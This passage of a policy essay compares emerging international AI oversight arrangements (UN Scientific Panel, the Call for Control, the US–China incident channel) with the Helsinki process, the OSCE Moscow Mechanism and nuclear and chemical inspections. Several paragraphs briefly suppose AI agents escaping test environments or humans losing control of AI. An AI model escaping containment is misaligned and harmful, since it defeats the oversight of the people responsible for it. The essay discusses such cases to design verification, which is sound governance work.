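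The Panel cannot demand documents, test a model or rate a country's safety rules. It relies on published research and on what people with inside knowledge are willing to tell it. In September 2026 it released a brief on AI safety and the risk of humans losing control of AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies and AI safety institutes, to engage with the Panel, according to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, but these experts are not obliged to do so.

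The AI Panel's findings could still help a state that wants to hold another responsible for harm, much as the findings of the UN's climate panel influenced the International Court of Justice's climate opinion. But the climate panel took decades to acquire that authority, and the AI Panel has had members only since February 2026.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss how to cooperate on AI. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. A delegate may ask another government about its AI laboratories, but that government has no duty to reply. Countries do not submit reports for others to examine, and the meeting has no power to decide that anyone has broken a rule. Both UN bodies deal only with civilian AI, and states discuss autonomous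 weapons in separate talks.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September 2026. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
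- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and help countries in all regions obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

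The official list has 22 names but covers only 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The list remains open to others, but no leader of the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan is on it, so it lacks the governments best placed to open frontier laboratories to review.

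The Call is a political statement that creates no legal duties, so a leader's signature does not oblige a country to answer questions about AI. It needs no ratification and has no secretariat or deadlines. It does show that some governments want shared incident reports and verification, two forms of scrutiny they lack. But the third request commits them only to considering an institution. It leaves open which capabilities would trigger a meeting and what the institution would be allowed to verify, questions that researchers have tried to answer in draft treaties.

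The first request concerns independent evaluators, who might work for a private organisation in the developer's own country. Foreign governments would see the results only if someone shared them.

The European Parliament made a similar appeal on 12 November 2026. It voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and covering technologies with global effects on security and society, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution does not bind governments either.

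### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, which did not join the Call, made their own arrangement the same month. Their officials discussed AI at trade consultations before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States used the talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

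The White House announced in a fact sheet on 25 September that the United States and China had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", US President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

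Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff and domestic reporting rules. He expected its survival to depend on how well the two governments protect the sensitive information they exchange. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Such a channel suits accidents better, because a government has some reason to warn a rival about an escaped AI agent, if only to avoid being blamed for an attack, but is unlikely to announce an attack it ordered.

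Of the five forms of scrutiny, the dialogue lets each government ask the other questions, and the channel lets each report on itself. Neither government has publicly accepted a duty to answer, and neither can check what the other tells it. Other countries have no part in the arrangement, so Australia would not learn about another Medicare breach through it. The Trump administration does not want the arrangement to become stronger. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

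In a speech shortly before Trump and Xi met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also said they were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. By sharing test methods, each side would learn how the other looks for dangers, but not what it has found in a particular model. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that Bessent intended the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

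Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, saying Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

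If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the November 2024 one, in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the newer understanding gives neither side a way to check the other's weapons, and without an agreed text the two governments could later disagree about what their leaders promised.

The leaders' conversation may be all that came of the exchange due by November. Neither Rediff nor VOA reports a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing practices or the opening of the incident channel. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, had argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow. The November meeting fits the expectation of Sam Bresnick of Georgetown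 University, who thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

### Who may examine what

| Instrument | Status | Who may examine what | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force; one of five required ratifications by October 2026 | Other parties may discuss a government's reports on how it applies the convention, excluding defence | Recommendations; negotiations over disputes |
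| EU AI Act: companies | In force; Commission enforces model rules since August 2026 | The Commission may evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market | Requests to change or withdraw a model; fines |
| EU AI Act: member states | In force | The AI Board may discuss the resources of national authorities; the Commission and other members may challenge a failure to apply the Act | Recommendations; binding court judgments |
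| UN Scientific Panel | Active | Experts may assess research on civilian AI, with no access to laboratories | Annual reports and briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue | Annual meetings from 2026 | Governments may ask about civilian AI policy; nobody must answer | Discussion |
| Call for Control | Non-binding statement | Nobody gains a right to examine anything | Political pressure |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Agreed in September 2026; details undefined | Each government may question the other, which chooses what to disclose | Exchanges of views; possible warnings |

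## How did a state's treatment of its own people become a concern of other states?

In 1975, a European government could refuse to discuss how it treated its own citizens by calling the subject an internal affair. By 1991, a group of other governments could send experts to investigate without that government's permission. European and North American states made this change mostly through political promises rather than treaties. United Nations procedures cover more countries but intrude less. Researchers disagree about how much this scrutiny has improved governments' behaviour.

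### Two principles in the Helsinki Final Act

The change began at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a Cold War negotiation between the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European state. The CSCE produced the *Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975), a political document that the leaders of 35 countries signed in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. The Final Act contains ten principles for relations between the signatories, two of which were hard to reconcile.

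Principle VI of the Helsinki Accords forbids intervention in another state's domestic affairs. It covers direct and indirect intervention, armed force, economic and political coercion, and support for terrorism or violent subversion, according to a summary by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. Principle VII commits the same states to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion. Communist leaders accepted Principle VII as part of a bargain. Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, a textbook account, says they were pleased that the West had at last officially accepted Eastern Europe's post-war borders.

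If an American diplomat asked about a jailed Soviet dissident, Moscow could call the question an intervention, which Principle VI prohibited. The diplomat could reply that asking a question was not coercion and that the Soviet Union had made a promise that covered dissidents in Principle VII. The Final Act did not settle the argument, because all ten principles carried equal weight and each had to be interpreted in light of the others. But the signatories also agreed to meet again, starting in Belgrade in 1977, to exchange views on how they were carrying out the Final Act, and these meetings gave Western governments an agreed occasion to ask such questions.

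### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

Soviet citizens supplied much of the material for those questions. In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to collect evidence of violations and pass it to the governments that had signed the Final Act. Similar groups formed in other Soviet republics. In Czechoslovakia, the Charter 77 manifesto also cited the Final Act. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile.

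At the Belgrade meeting of October 1977 to March 1978, the American delegation raised individual dissidents' cases, which made some of its allies uneasy. Soviet delegates objected that this was interference. The closing document did not mention human rights, but it set a date for another meeting, so the Soviet Union would have to face the same questions again.

The Madrid meeting opened in November 1980, less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and disputes over martial law in Poland and other issues prolonged it until September 1983. More Western delegations named prisoners than before. The closing document added commitments on trade unions and religious freedom, and scheduled a meeting of experts on human rights in Ottawa in 1985. The Ottawa meeting ended without an agreed text, but the Soviet Union had accepted a meeting devoted entirely to a subject it had called internal.

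By the time the Vienna meeting opened in November 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and the Soviet Union wanted to host a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments withheld agreement while they waited for improvements. Over the next two years, the Soviet authorities released many political prisoners, let more people emigrate and stopped jamming foreign radio stations. In January 1989 the participants agreed to hold conferences in Paris, Copenhagen and Moscow on what they now called the human dimension, meaning human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also adopted a procedure for questioning one another between meetings.

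### The Vienna Mechanism

Under this procedure, the Vienna Mechanism, a government can ask another in writing about a case or a general situation, request a meeting about it, inform all the other states, and raise it at a CSCE conference. The other government must respond. It had no deadline until the Copenhagen conference set one of four weeks in 1990. The CSCE's *Document of the Moscow Meeting of the Conference on the Human Dimension* (1991) shortened this to ten days for a written answer and said that meetings should normally take place within a week of the request.

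In 1989, sixteen countries used the mechanism to ask Czechoslovakia about the arrest of the playwright Václav Havel (Benedek, 2025, *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*). Havel became the country's president that December, though mass protests contributed far more to this than diplomatic letters did.

Governments still use the procedure, including to follow up on investigations. In November 2021, 35 states asked Belarus what it had done about an expert's recommendations. The UK government's *Joint letter to Belarus* (2021) based the request on a 2010 summit declaration in which all participating states, including Belarus, accepted that their commitments were of "immediate and legitimate concern" to one another. Belarus responded. According to Benedek, Russia refused to answer similar questions that 41 states put to it in March 2024, although it claims to recognise the Vienna Mechanism.

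### Investigations without the host's consent

The Moscow conference opened on 10 September 1991, three weeks after a coup against Gorbachev failed. In its closing document, the participating states declared "categorically and irrevocably" that human dimension commitments are "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating States" and not exclusively internal affairs. A participating state could therefore no longer refuse a question about these commitments merely by calling the subject internal.

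The same document created the Moscow Mechanism, which lets states send experts to investigate. There are five ways to start a mission:

| Paragraph | Who starts the mission | Is the host's consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The host invites up to three experts | Yes |
| 8 | One or more states ask the host to invite experts | Yes |
| 9 | One state and at least five others, if the host sets up no mission within ten days of being asked or a mission leaves the issue unresolved | No |
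| 12 | One state and at least nine others, if the first sees a "particularly serious threat" to the commitments | No |
| 13 | A committee of all participating states, at the request of any of them | Normally yes, because the committee decides by consensus |

Six states can therefore send a mission after asking the host, and ten can send one without asking. The CSCE, renamed the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995, now has 57 participating states, so ten is less than a fifth of them. The OSCE notes that its chair and decision-making bodies play no part in launching such an investigation. The states agreed to the mechanism by consensus in 1991, and Russia, which now calls it outdated, cannot abolish it without another consensus.

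The states that request a mission under paragraph 9 or 12 pay for it and choose one expert, called a rapporteur, from a standing list. The host then has six days to choose a second, and the two experts choose a third. If the host does not respond, the first expert works alone. The experts originally had three weeks to report, but later amendments cut this to two weeks.

An unwilling host's duties to the experts are less clear. Grzebyk (2026), in *Report on Developments in Georgia in Respect of Human Rights*, reads the document as requiring full cooperation in every case. Benedek, who has served on three missions, finds little more in it than a ban on reprisals against people who talk to the experts. The text supports Grzebyk's reading, because it extends the duties of an inviting state, including letting the experts travel freely, to missions that other states impose. In practice, nobody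 can force a host to admit the experts.

### What the missions since 2020 could see

*Human dimension mechanism*, a list kept by the OSCE's human rights office (ODIHR), records 17 uses of the Moscow Mechanism up to January 2026, nine of them since 2020. Five of the nine concerned Russia's conduct in its war against Ukraine. Two concerned Belarus, one repression inside Russia and one Georgia.

For the five missions on the war, the requesting states first consulted Ukraine. Ukraine could invite the experts because the events concerned its territory or its people, so the experts could speak to Ukrainian officials and victims even though Russia refused to take part. Time was a greater problem for the first mission, which had three weeks in March and April 2022 and could not look closely at the killings in Bucha. The same states therefore requested a second mission that June.

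In 2025, 41 states requested a mission on Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners of war. *Russia 'arbitrarily' executes Ukrainian prisoners of war* reports that the mission's three experts interviewed former prisoners and used written testimony. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia had refused to cooperate, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine welcomes OSCE findings on Russia’s abuse of POWs*. The experts could learn a good deal about the camps from former prisoners, but much less about the prisoners still held there.

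States under investigation have often denied visas to the experts. Security and Human Rights Monitor reports that two wartime reports, on Russia and Belarus, had to be researched from abroad for this reason. The expert on Russia narrowed a very broad mandate to the country's laws and administrative practice, which an outsider can study largely from published texts. Benedek, who investigated Belarus alone in 2020, describes how experts working from abroad combine interviews with victims, reports from campaign groups, satellite images and online material, and check them against one another.

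Georgia allowed much more. Twenty-three states asked in January 2026 for an investigation of developments there since spring 2024. Georgia did not appoint its own expert, so Grzebyk was the sole rapporteur, but the government helped arrange her visit. Over two days in Tbilisi, she and her assistant met officials from ten institutions, including the interior ministry and the prosecution service, as well as members of the opposition. They also held 24 interviews online. She had 14 days in all, and warned that the absence of an issue from her report did not mean there was no violation.

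Grzebyk found a pattern of violence against protesters, opposition leaders and journalists, with almost complete impunity for those responsible. She thanked the government for its "excellent cooperation". JAMnews' *Georgia’s government called the critical OSCE Moscow Mechanism report biased* (2026) reports that the government's OSCE representative still called the conclusions politically biased and said that some recommendations exceeded the mandate. A state that admits an expert can therefore still reject the findings, but it is harder for that state to claim that its side was not heard.

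The OSCE's Permanent Council, in which every participating state has a seat, discusses each report. It cannot act if the state concerned objects, and nobody is responsible for checking whether that state carries out the recommendations. But Benedek credits a 1993 report with helping to create the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. His own report on Belarus led 19 states to support a group of campaign organisations that preserves evidence for future prosecutions.

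### Complaints between states at the United Nations

An expert's report can also provide a basis for a formal complaint. Grzebyk suggested that other states consider complaining about Georgia to the European Court of Human Rights or the UN Committee against Torture. States can use only the procedures that the accused state has accepted. Georgia, for example, allows other states to complain about torture but has not accepted their complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

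Under the UN's racial discrimination convention of 1965, any party can complain about another to the committee of experts that monitors the convention, without that state's separate consent. But no state used this procedure, or a similar one under another UN human rights treaty, until 2018. That March, Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had cut ties with it and ordered Qataris to leave. In April, the State of Palestine complained about Israel.

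The accused state has three months to explain itself. If the two sides do not settle within six months, either can return the matter to the committee, which decides whether it may hear the complaint. A five-member commission then looks for a friendly solution and, if it finds none, reports on the facts and makes non-binding recommendations. Qatar's cases ended after the Gulf states repaired their relations in January 2021. In the Palestinian case, the commission did not complete its report until 2024, six years after the complaint.

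Governments in Europe have used such complaints for longer, and a case against Greece shows the main risk, which is that the accused state may leave the organisation. In 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about the military regime there, although their own citizens were not the victims. Investigators from the European Commission of Human Rights heard witnesses and concluded that the regime practised torture. Greece left the Council of Europe in December 1969, before the other members could suspend it, and returned only after the regime fell in 1974. The complaint established the facts but did not protect Greeks while the regime lasted.

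### The Universal Periodic Review

The UN General Assembly created the Universal Periodic Review in 2006, partly to avoid singling out individual governments, as complaints do. For years, the UN's human rights commission had faced accusations that it attacked some countries and protected others. Each state is reviewed about every five years. The reviewers work from the state's own report, a UN summary of findings by UN experts and committees, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and others. Any UN member may speak at the public session, which lasts three and a half hours, so most get only a minute or two.

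The state then says whether it supports each recommendation or merely notes it, which is a polite way to decline. Governments find it easier to support a recommendation to "continue efforts" than one to repeal a particular law, so a high acceptance rate can reflect vague recommendations. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that states criticised their strategic partners less harshly but were more willing to accept criticism from them.

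The review carries no penalty for staying away, so its universal coverage depends on every government choosing to attend. Israel missed its session in January 2013 but attended a rescheduled one that October. The United States took part in 2010, 2015 and 2020, and accepted about four-fifths of the recommendations from the 2020 review at least in part. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not take part in the next review, and no American delegation appeared on 7 November. Campaign groups had already filed their submissions, but nobody was there to answer questions about them. The Human Rights Council expressed regret, called on the United States to cooperate and postponed the session to 2026.

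### Do the treaties and reviews change behaviour?

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, compared 166 countries over nearly four decades on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Hathaway used statistical models to separate the effect of ratifying a treaty from factors such as wealth, war and democracy. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practice, and in several cases the countries that ratified did worse than expected. She argued that when monitoring is weak, a government can improve its reputation abroad by joining a treaty without having to do much more, which may even reduce the pressure for real change.

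This kind of comparison cannot easily show what a country would have done without the treaty. The data also came largely from reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, whose standards changed over time. Christopher Fariss argued in a 2014 article that monitors were looking harder and classifying more acts as abuse, which hid real improvements. When he allowed for this in a later study, countries that ratified treaties tended to have better records. His correction depends on assumptions about how the standards changed, but it removes much of the support for Hathaway's more pessimistic finding.

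In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons used case studies and statistical models to examine which countries human rights treaties could be expected to change. The models tried to account for governments' reasons for ratifying. She found benefits mainly in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success. Campaigners and lawyers there could use the treaties in politics and in court. Stable democracies had less to gain, and in firm dictatorships few people could safely demand their rights. On this account, the pressure comes mostly from a country's own citizens, with foreign governments supporting it.

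Studies of recommendations have had similar results. UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that monitors the Universal Periodic Review, surveyed governments, campaign groups and national human rights bodies roughly halfway between their countries' reviews. It reported in 2014 that 48 per cent of the recommendations it examined had led to at least partial action. Since every country goes through the review, there was no comparison group, and some governments would have acted anyway. In a 2015 study, Jasper Krommendijk found that most of the UN committees' recommendations to the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland had little effect. Those that did have an effect usually had domestic organisations campaigning for them.

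Regular reporting may do more than any single recommendation. In a 2019 study of the Convention against Torture, Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons found that countries that repeatedly reported to its committee and answered its questions tended to reduce torture over time. These governments may already have been more willing to improve, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

### How much did Helsinki contribute to the end of communism?

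Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Dissidents could cite promises that their own governments had published, and Western governments had a reason to keep raising the dissidents' cases. The Act also helped reformers around Gorbachev, who needed better relations with the West and could present change as fulfilling an existing commitment. The concessions during the Vienna meeting fit this account well, because Moscow wanted something that the other participants could withhold.

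In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin puts much more weight on the communist governments' debts and loss of confidence. He argues that outside Poland the organised opposition was too small to bring down a state. Arrests had forced the Moscow Helsinki group to disband by 1982, which supports part of his argument. Poland's Solidarity movement, which had about ten million members at its height, grew out of strikes. Gorbachev's decision not to send troops in 1989 also mattered a great deal.

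Albania offers a rough comparison with the countries that took part in the Helsinki process. It was the only communist state in Europe that refused to, and its communist government also fell, a year or two after the others. The Final Act was therefore not necessary for such a government to collapse, though it may have influenced how other countries changed. Its effect on what governments could say to one another is easier to demonstrate. In 1977 a Soviet delegation called human rights an internal affair, but in 1991 the Soviet Union signed a document rejecting that position.

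### What carries over to AI

The method used at Helsinki could work for AI. Governments could start with a political promise because they also set a date for the next meeting, where they could compare the promise with particular cases. Existing AI arrangements have only parts of this method. The Call for Control has shared aims but no schedule of meetings. Meetings are scheduled for the UN's Global Dialogue, but there are no specific promises to review at them.

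States could also copy the Moscow thresholds. If Australia, the United States and the Call's other signatories had all accepted such a procedure, Australia and nine others could have sent experts to examine how the American government had supervised OpenAI before the Medicare breach. The United States would have needed to consent only when the procedure was adopted.

The main difference between monitoring human rights and monitoring AI development is the evidence available. Victims of torture can describe what happened, and those who escape abroad can do so even when their government lets no investigators in. A training run may harm no one, and the few people who understand it usually work for the developer under confidentiality agreements. An AI expert who could not enter the country might learn little more than a journalist would.

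AI incidents are somewhat closer to human rights cases. After the Medicare breach, Australia could examine its own servers, but it could not examine what OpenAI's staff had noticed. Employees might provide that information, so the Moscow Document's ban on reprisals against people who speak to a mission would be worth copying. The ban would help only if national law also protected employees from dismissal and trade-secret lawsuits.

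A state's claim that it needs secrecy is also harder to dismiss as an excuse when the subject is AI rather than human rights. An honest report on a country's prisons would not help a rival catch up, but details of how a company trained a model might. Reviewers would need a way to check that a model is safe without learning how it was trained.

Simmons's findings also suggest a political difficulty for an AI agreement between the United States and China. She found that human rights treaties had the clearest effects in countries that fall between long-established democracies, such as the United States, and one-party states, such as China. American campaigners can already use the courts and the press without a treaty, and Chinese campaigners have little room to use either. An AI agreement might still have more effect than a human rights treaty, because an escaped agent can damage the other side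 directly, so each government has its own reason to insist that the other complies.

Better monitoring could also make AI safety appear to decline, as Fariss argued it had for human rights. A country that requires companies to report every AI escape from a test environment will record more escapes than one that doesn't. Reviewers would have to compare how countries look for incidents before comparing how many they recorded.

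Finally, a mission on AI would need different experts. Moscow Mechanism rapporteurs are mostly lawyers, and they rely mainly on interviews and documents. When Grzebyk encountered allegations that the Georgian authorities had used chemicals against protesters, she recommended that Georgia clarify them by working with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has laboratories and trained inspectors. Whether a model can break out of its test environment is also a technical question, and a reviewer would need access to the model or its test records to answer it.

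## How did arms control open national programmes to inspection?

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, governments agreed to let foreign inspectors into reactors, chemical plants and missile bases. The inspectors usually answered a narrow question about things they could count or test, and the host could keep unrelated secrets. Inspection has worked much better for sites that a state declares than for those it hides, and several governments have stopped inspections when relations broke down. There are still no inspectors for biological weapons programmes, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary medical research.

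### Accounting for nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The safeguards' "exclusive purpose" is to verify that the state doesn't divert this material to nuclear explosives.

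The IAEA monitors nuclear material through bookkeeping. A state divides its plants into zones, measures what enters and leaves each one, and reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. The operator also periodically counts the material in each zone. Suppose a zone starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should hold 90 kg, but the operator counts only 89.2 kg, so 0.8 kg is "material unaccounted for". Inspectors take their own measurements and judge whether ordinary measurement error could explain the gap. For scale, the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

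The model agreement allows more inspection of more dangerous material, which it measures in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent counts as 4 effective kilograms. A plant with up to 5 effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the number of effective kilograms, or 450 if that is higher. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could receive up to 600 person-days of inspection a year.

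During routine inspections, inspectors may see the accounts and a set of "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state agree on after studying the plant's design. They give 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week elsewhere, though some visits can be unannounced. The host may reject individual inspectors, have officials accompany them, and require them to read sensitive designs on its premises. The IAEA may not share what it learns with other governments, except for information that its Board of Governors, a body of member states, needs for its work. Other states therefore mostly receive the IAEA's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

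The agreement covers peaceful activities, so a state may withdraw material for a permitted military use such as a submarine reactor. It must tell the IAEA, but it doesn't have to reveal classified details.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the declared buildings took up little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne led one of the inspection teams that the UN Security Council sent after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

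The first team arrived in May and soon found most of the declared material. It also found burned records and buildings that someone had wrecked further after the bombing. Iraq said that another site, Tarmiya, made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for that. Satellite or aerial photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium by a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned.

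Iraqi guards kept a second team of inspectors, who were looking for the magnets, out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment had gone. The inspectors then arrived at another camp without warning. Guards stopped them again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving at the back. Their colleagues caught up with the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

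*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimated that the programme had cost $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. An inspection system designed to check declared material had missed all this. The 1991 inspection teams did much better, but they had intelligence tips, a Security Council mandate and the threat of further sanctions. Few governments would accept such inspections voluntarily.

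### The Additional Protocol

Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, wrote in his memoir that the discovery "shook the world" and led governments to agree on stronger safeguards, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the 2003 war. The old rules allowed special inspections beyond the declared sites, but the IAEA needed the host's agreement to enter them. It could refer a dispute to its Board, which could demand urgent action. The IAEA sought a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, after samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to open two sites and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

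In 1997, the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its exports of specialised equipment, its plans for the next ten years, and its nuclear research, even when that research involves no nuclear material. The government must also make "every reasonable effort" to report on certain sensitive private research, such as work on enrichment, that it neither funds nor controls.

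Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take environmental samples at undeclared places they choose, because dust can contain microscopic traces of enriched uranium. If the state can't provide access, it must try to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means. The state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, but the inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden.

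The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By June 2026, 140 states had both it and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. The protocol affects what the IAEA is prepared to conclude about a state. For 31 states without it, the IAEA could confirm for 2024 only that declared material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA draws a "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, only after much wider checks. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that, for 2025, 75 states had received the broader conclusion and the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements.

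Safeguards also depend on continued access. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States attacked three, according to the IAEA (2026). A year later, inspectors still could not enter some key sites in Iran, which had held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the American strikes, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). The European Union blames Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. The dispute contributed to the failure of the 2026 NPT review conference, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Other governments may conclude from the attacks that declaring a site to inspectors doesn't protect it and could help an enemy find it.

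### Different rules for nuclear-weapon states

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to this during the treaty negotiations in 1967, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. They had large civilian nuclear industries and worried about bearing costs that their American competitors would escape. The United States responded by offering to open its civilian facilities to inspection, and its agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1980.

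All five recognised nuclear-weapon states now have voluntary safeguards agreements. The IAEA checks only selected facilities in these countries, and they may withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each state also chooses which measures of the Additional Protocol to accept. *Complementary access*, a rule of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows the IAEA to visit undeclared locations in the United States only if the US government agrees. Before inspectors arrive, a site may identify military technology and national security information to protect, according to BIS. US law also requires the government to give the site's owner or operator written notice before each visit, according to the text on FindLaw.

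These visits can show that inspections don't ruin a country's industry, but they reveal almost nothing about its weapons. Most states accepted this unequal treatment because they wanted civilian nuclear technology and assurance about their neighbours. An AI agreement on the same pattern would subject every state to inspection except those whose laboratories are the main reason for the agreement.

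### Routine inspections of the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rules for every party. It opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, and it bans chemical weapons completely. Parties declare any weapons and weapons factories, and also civilian plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities. The lists, called schedules, depend on risk:

- Schedule 1 has warfare agents such as sarin, which have very few peaceful uses.
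- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, including thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that industry now uses in large quantities to make plastics.

Many plants that make other organic chemicals must be declared too, because they could switch to weapons.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends its own staff to check these declarations. It gives at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 plant. Inspectors compare the plant's records and equipment with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 production. If they analyse a sample, they can set the instrument to report only chemicals relevant to the convention, so the company doesn't have to disclose the rest of its recipe. The OPCW carried out about 240 industrial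 inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

Private companies helped make inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention possible. Industry associations advised the negotiators, and governments held trial inspections at working plants to find out what inspectors might learn by accident. Companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention, since it prohibits trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined.

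The OPCW has verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. The OPCW has had less success with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

### A challenge inspection from request to report

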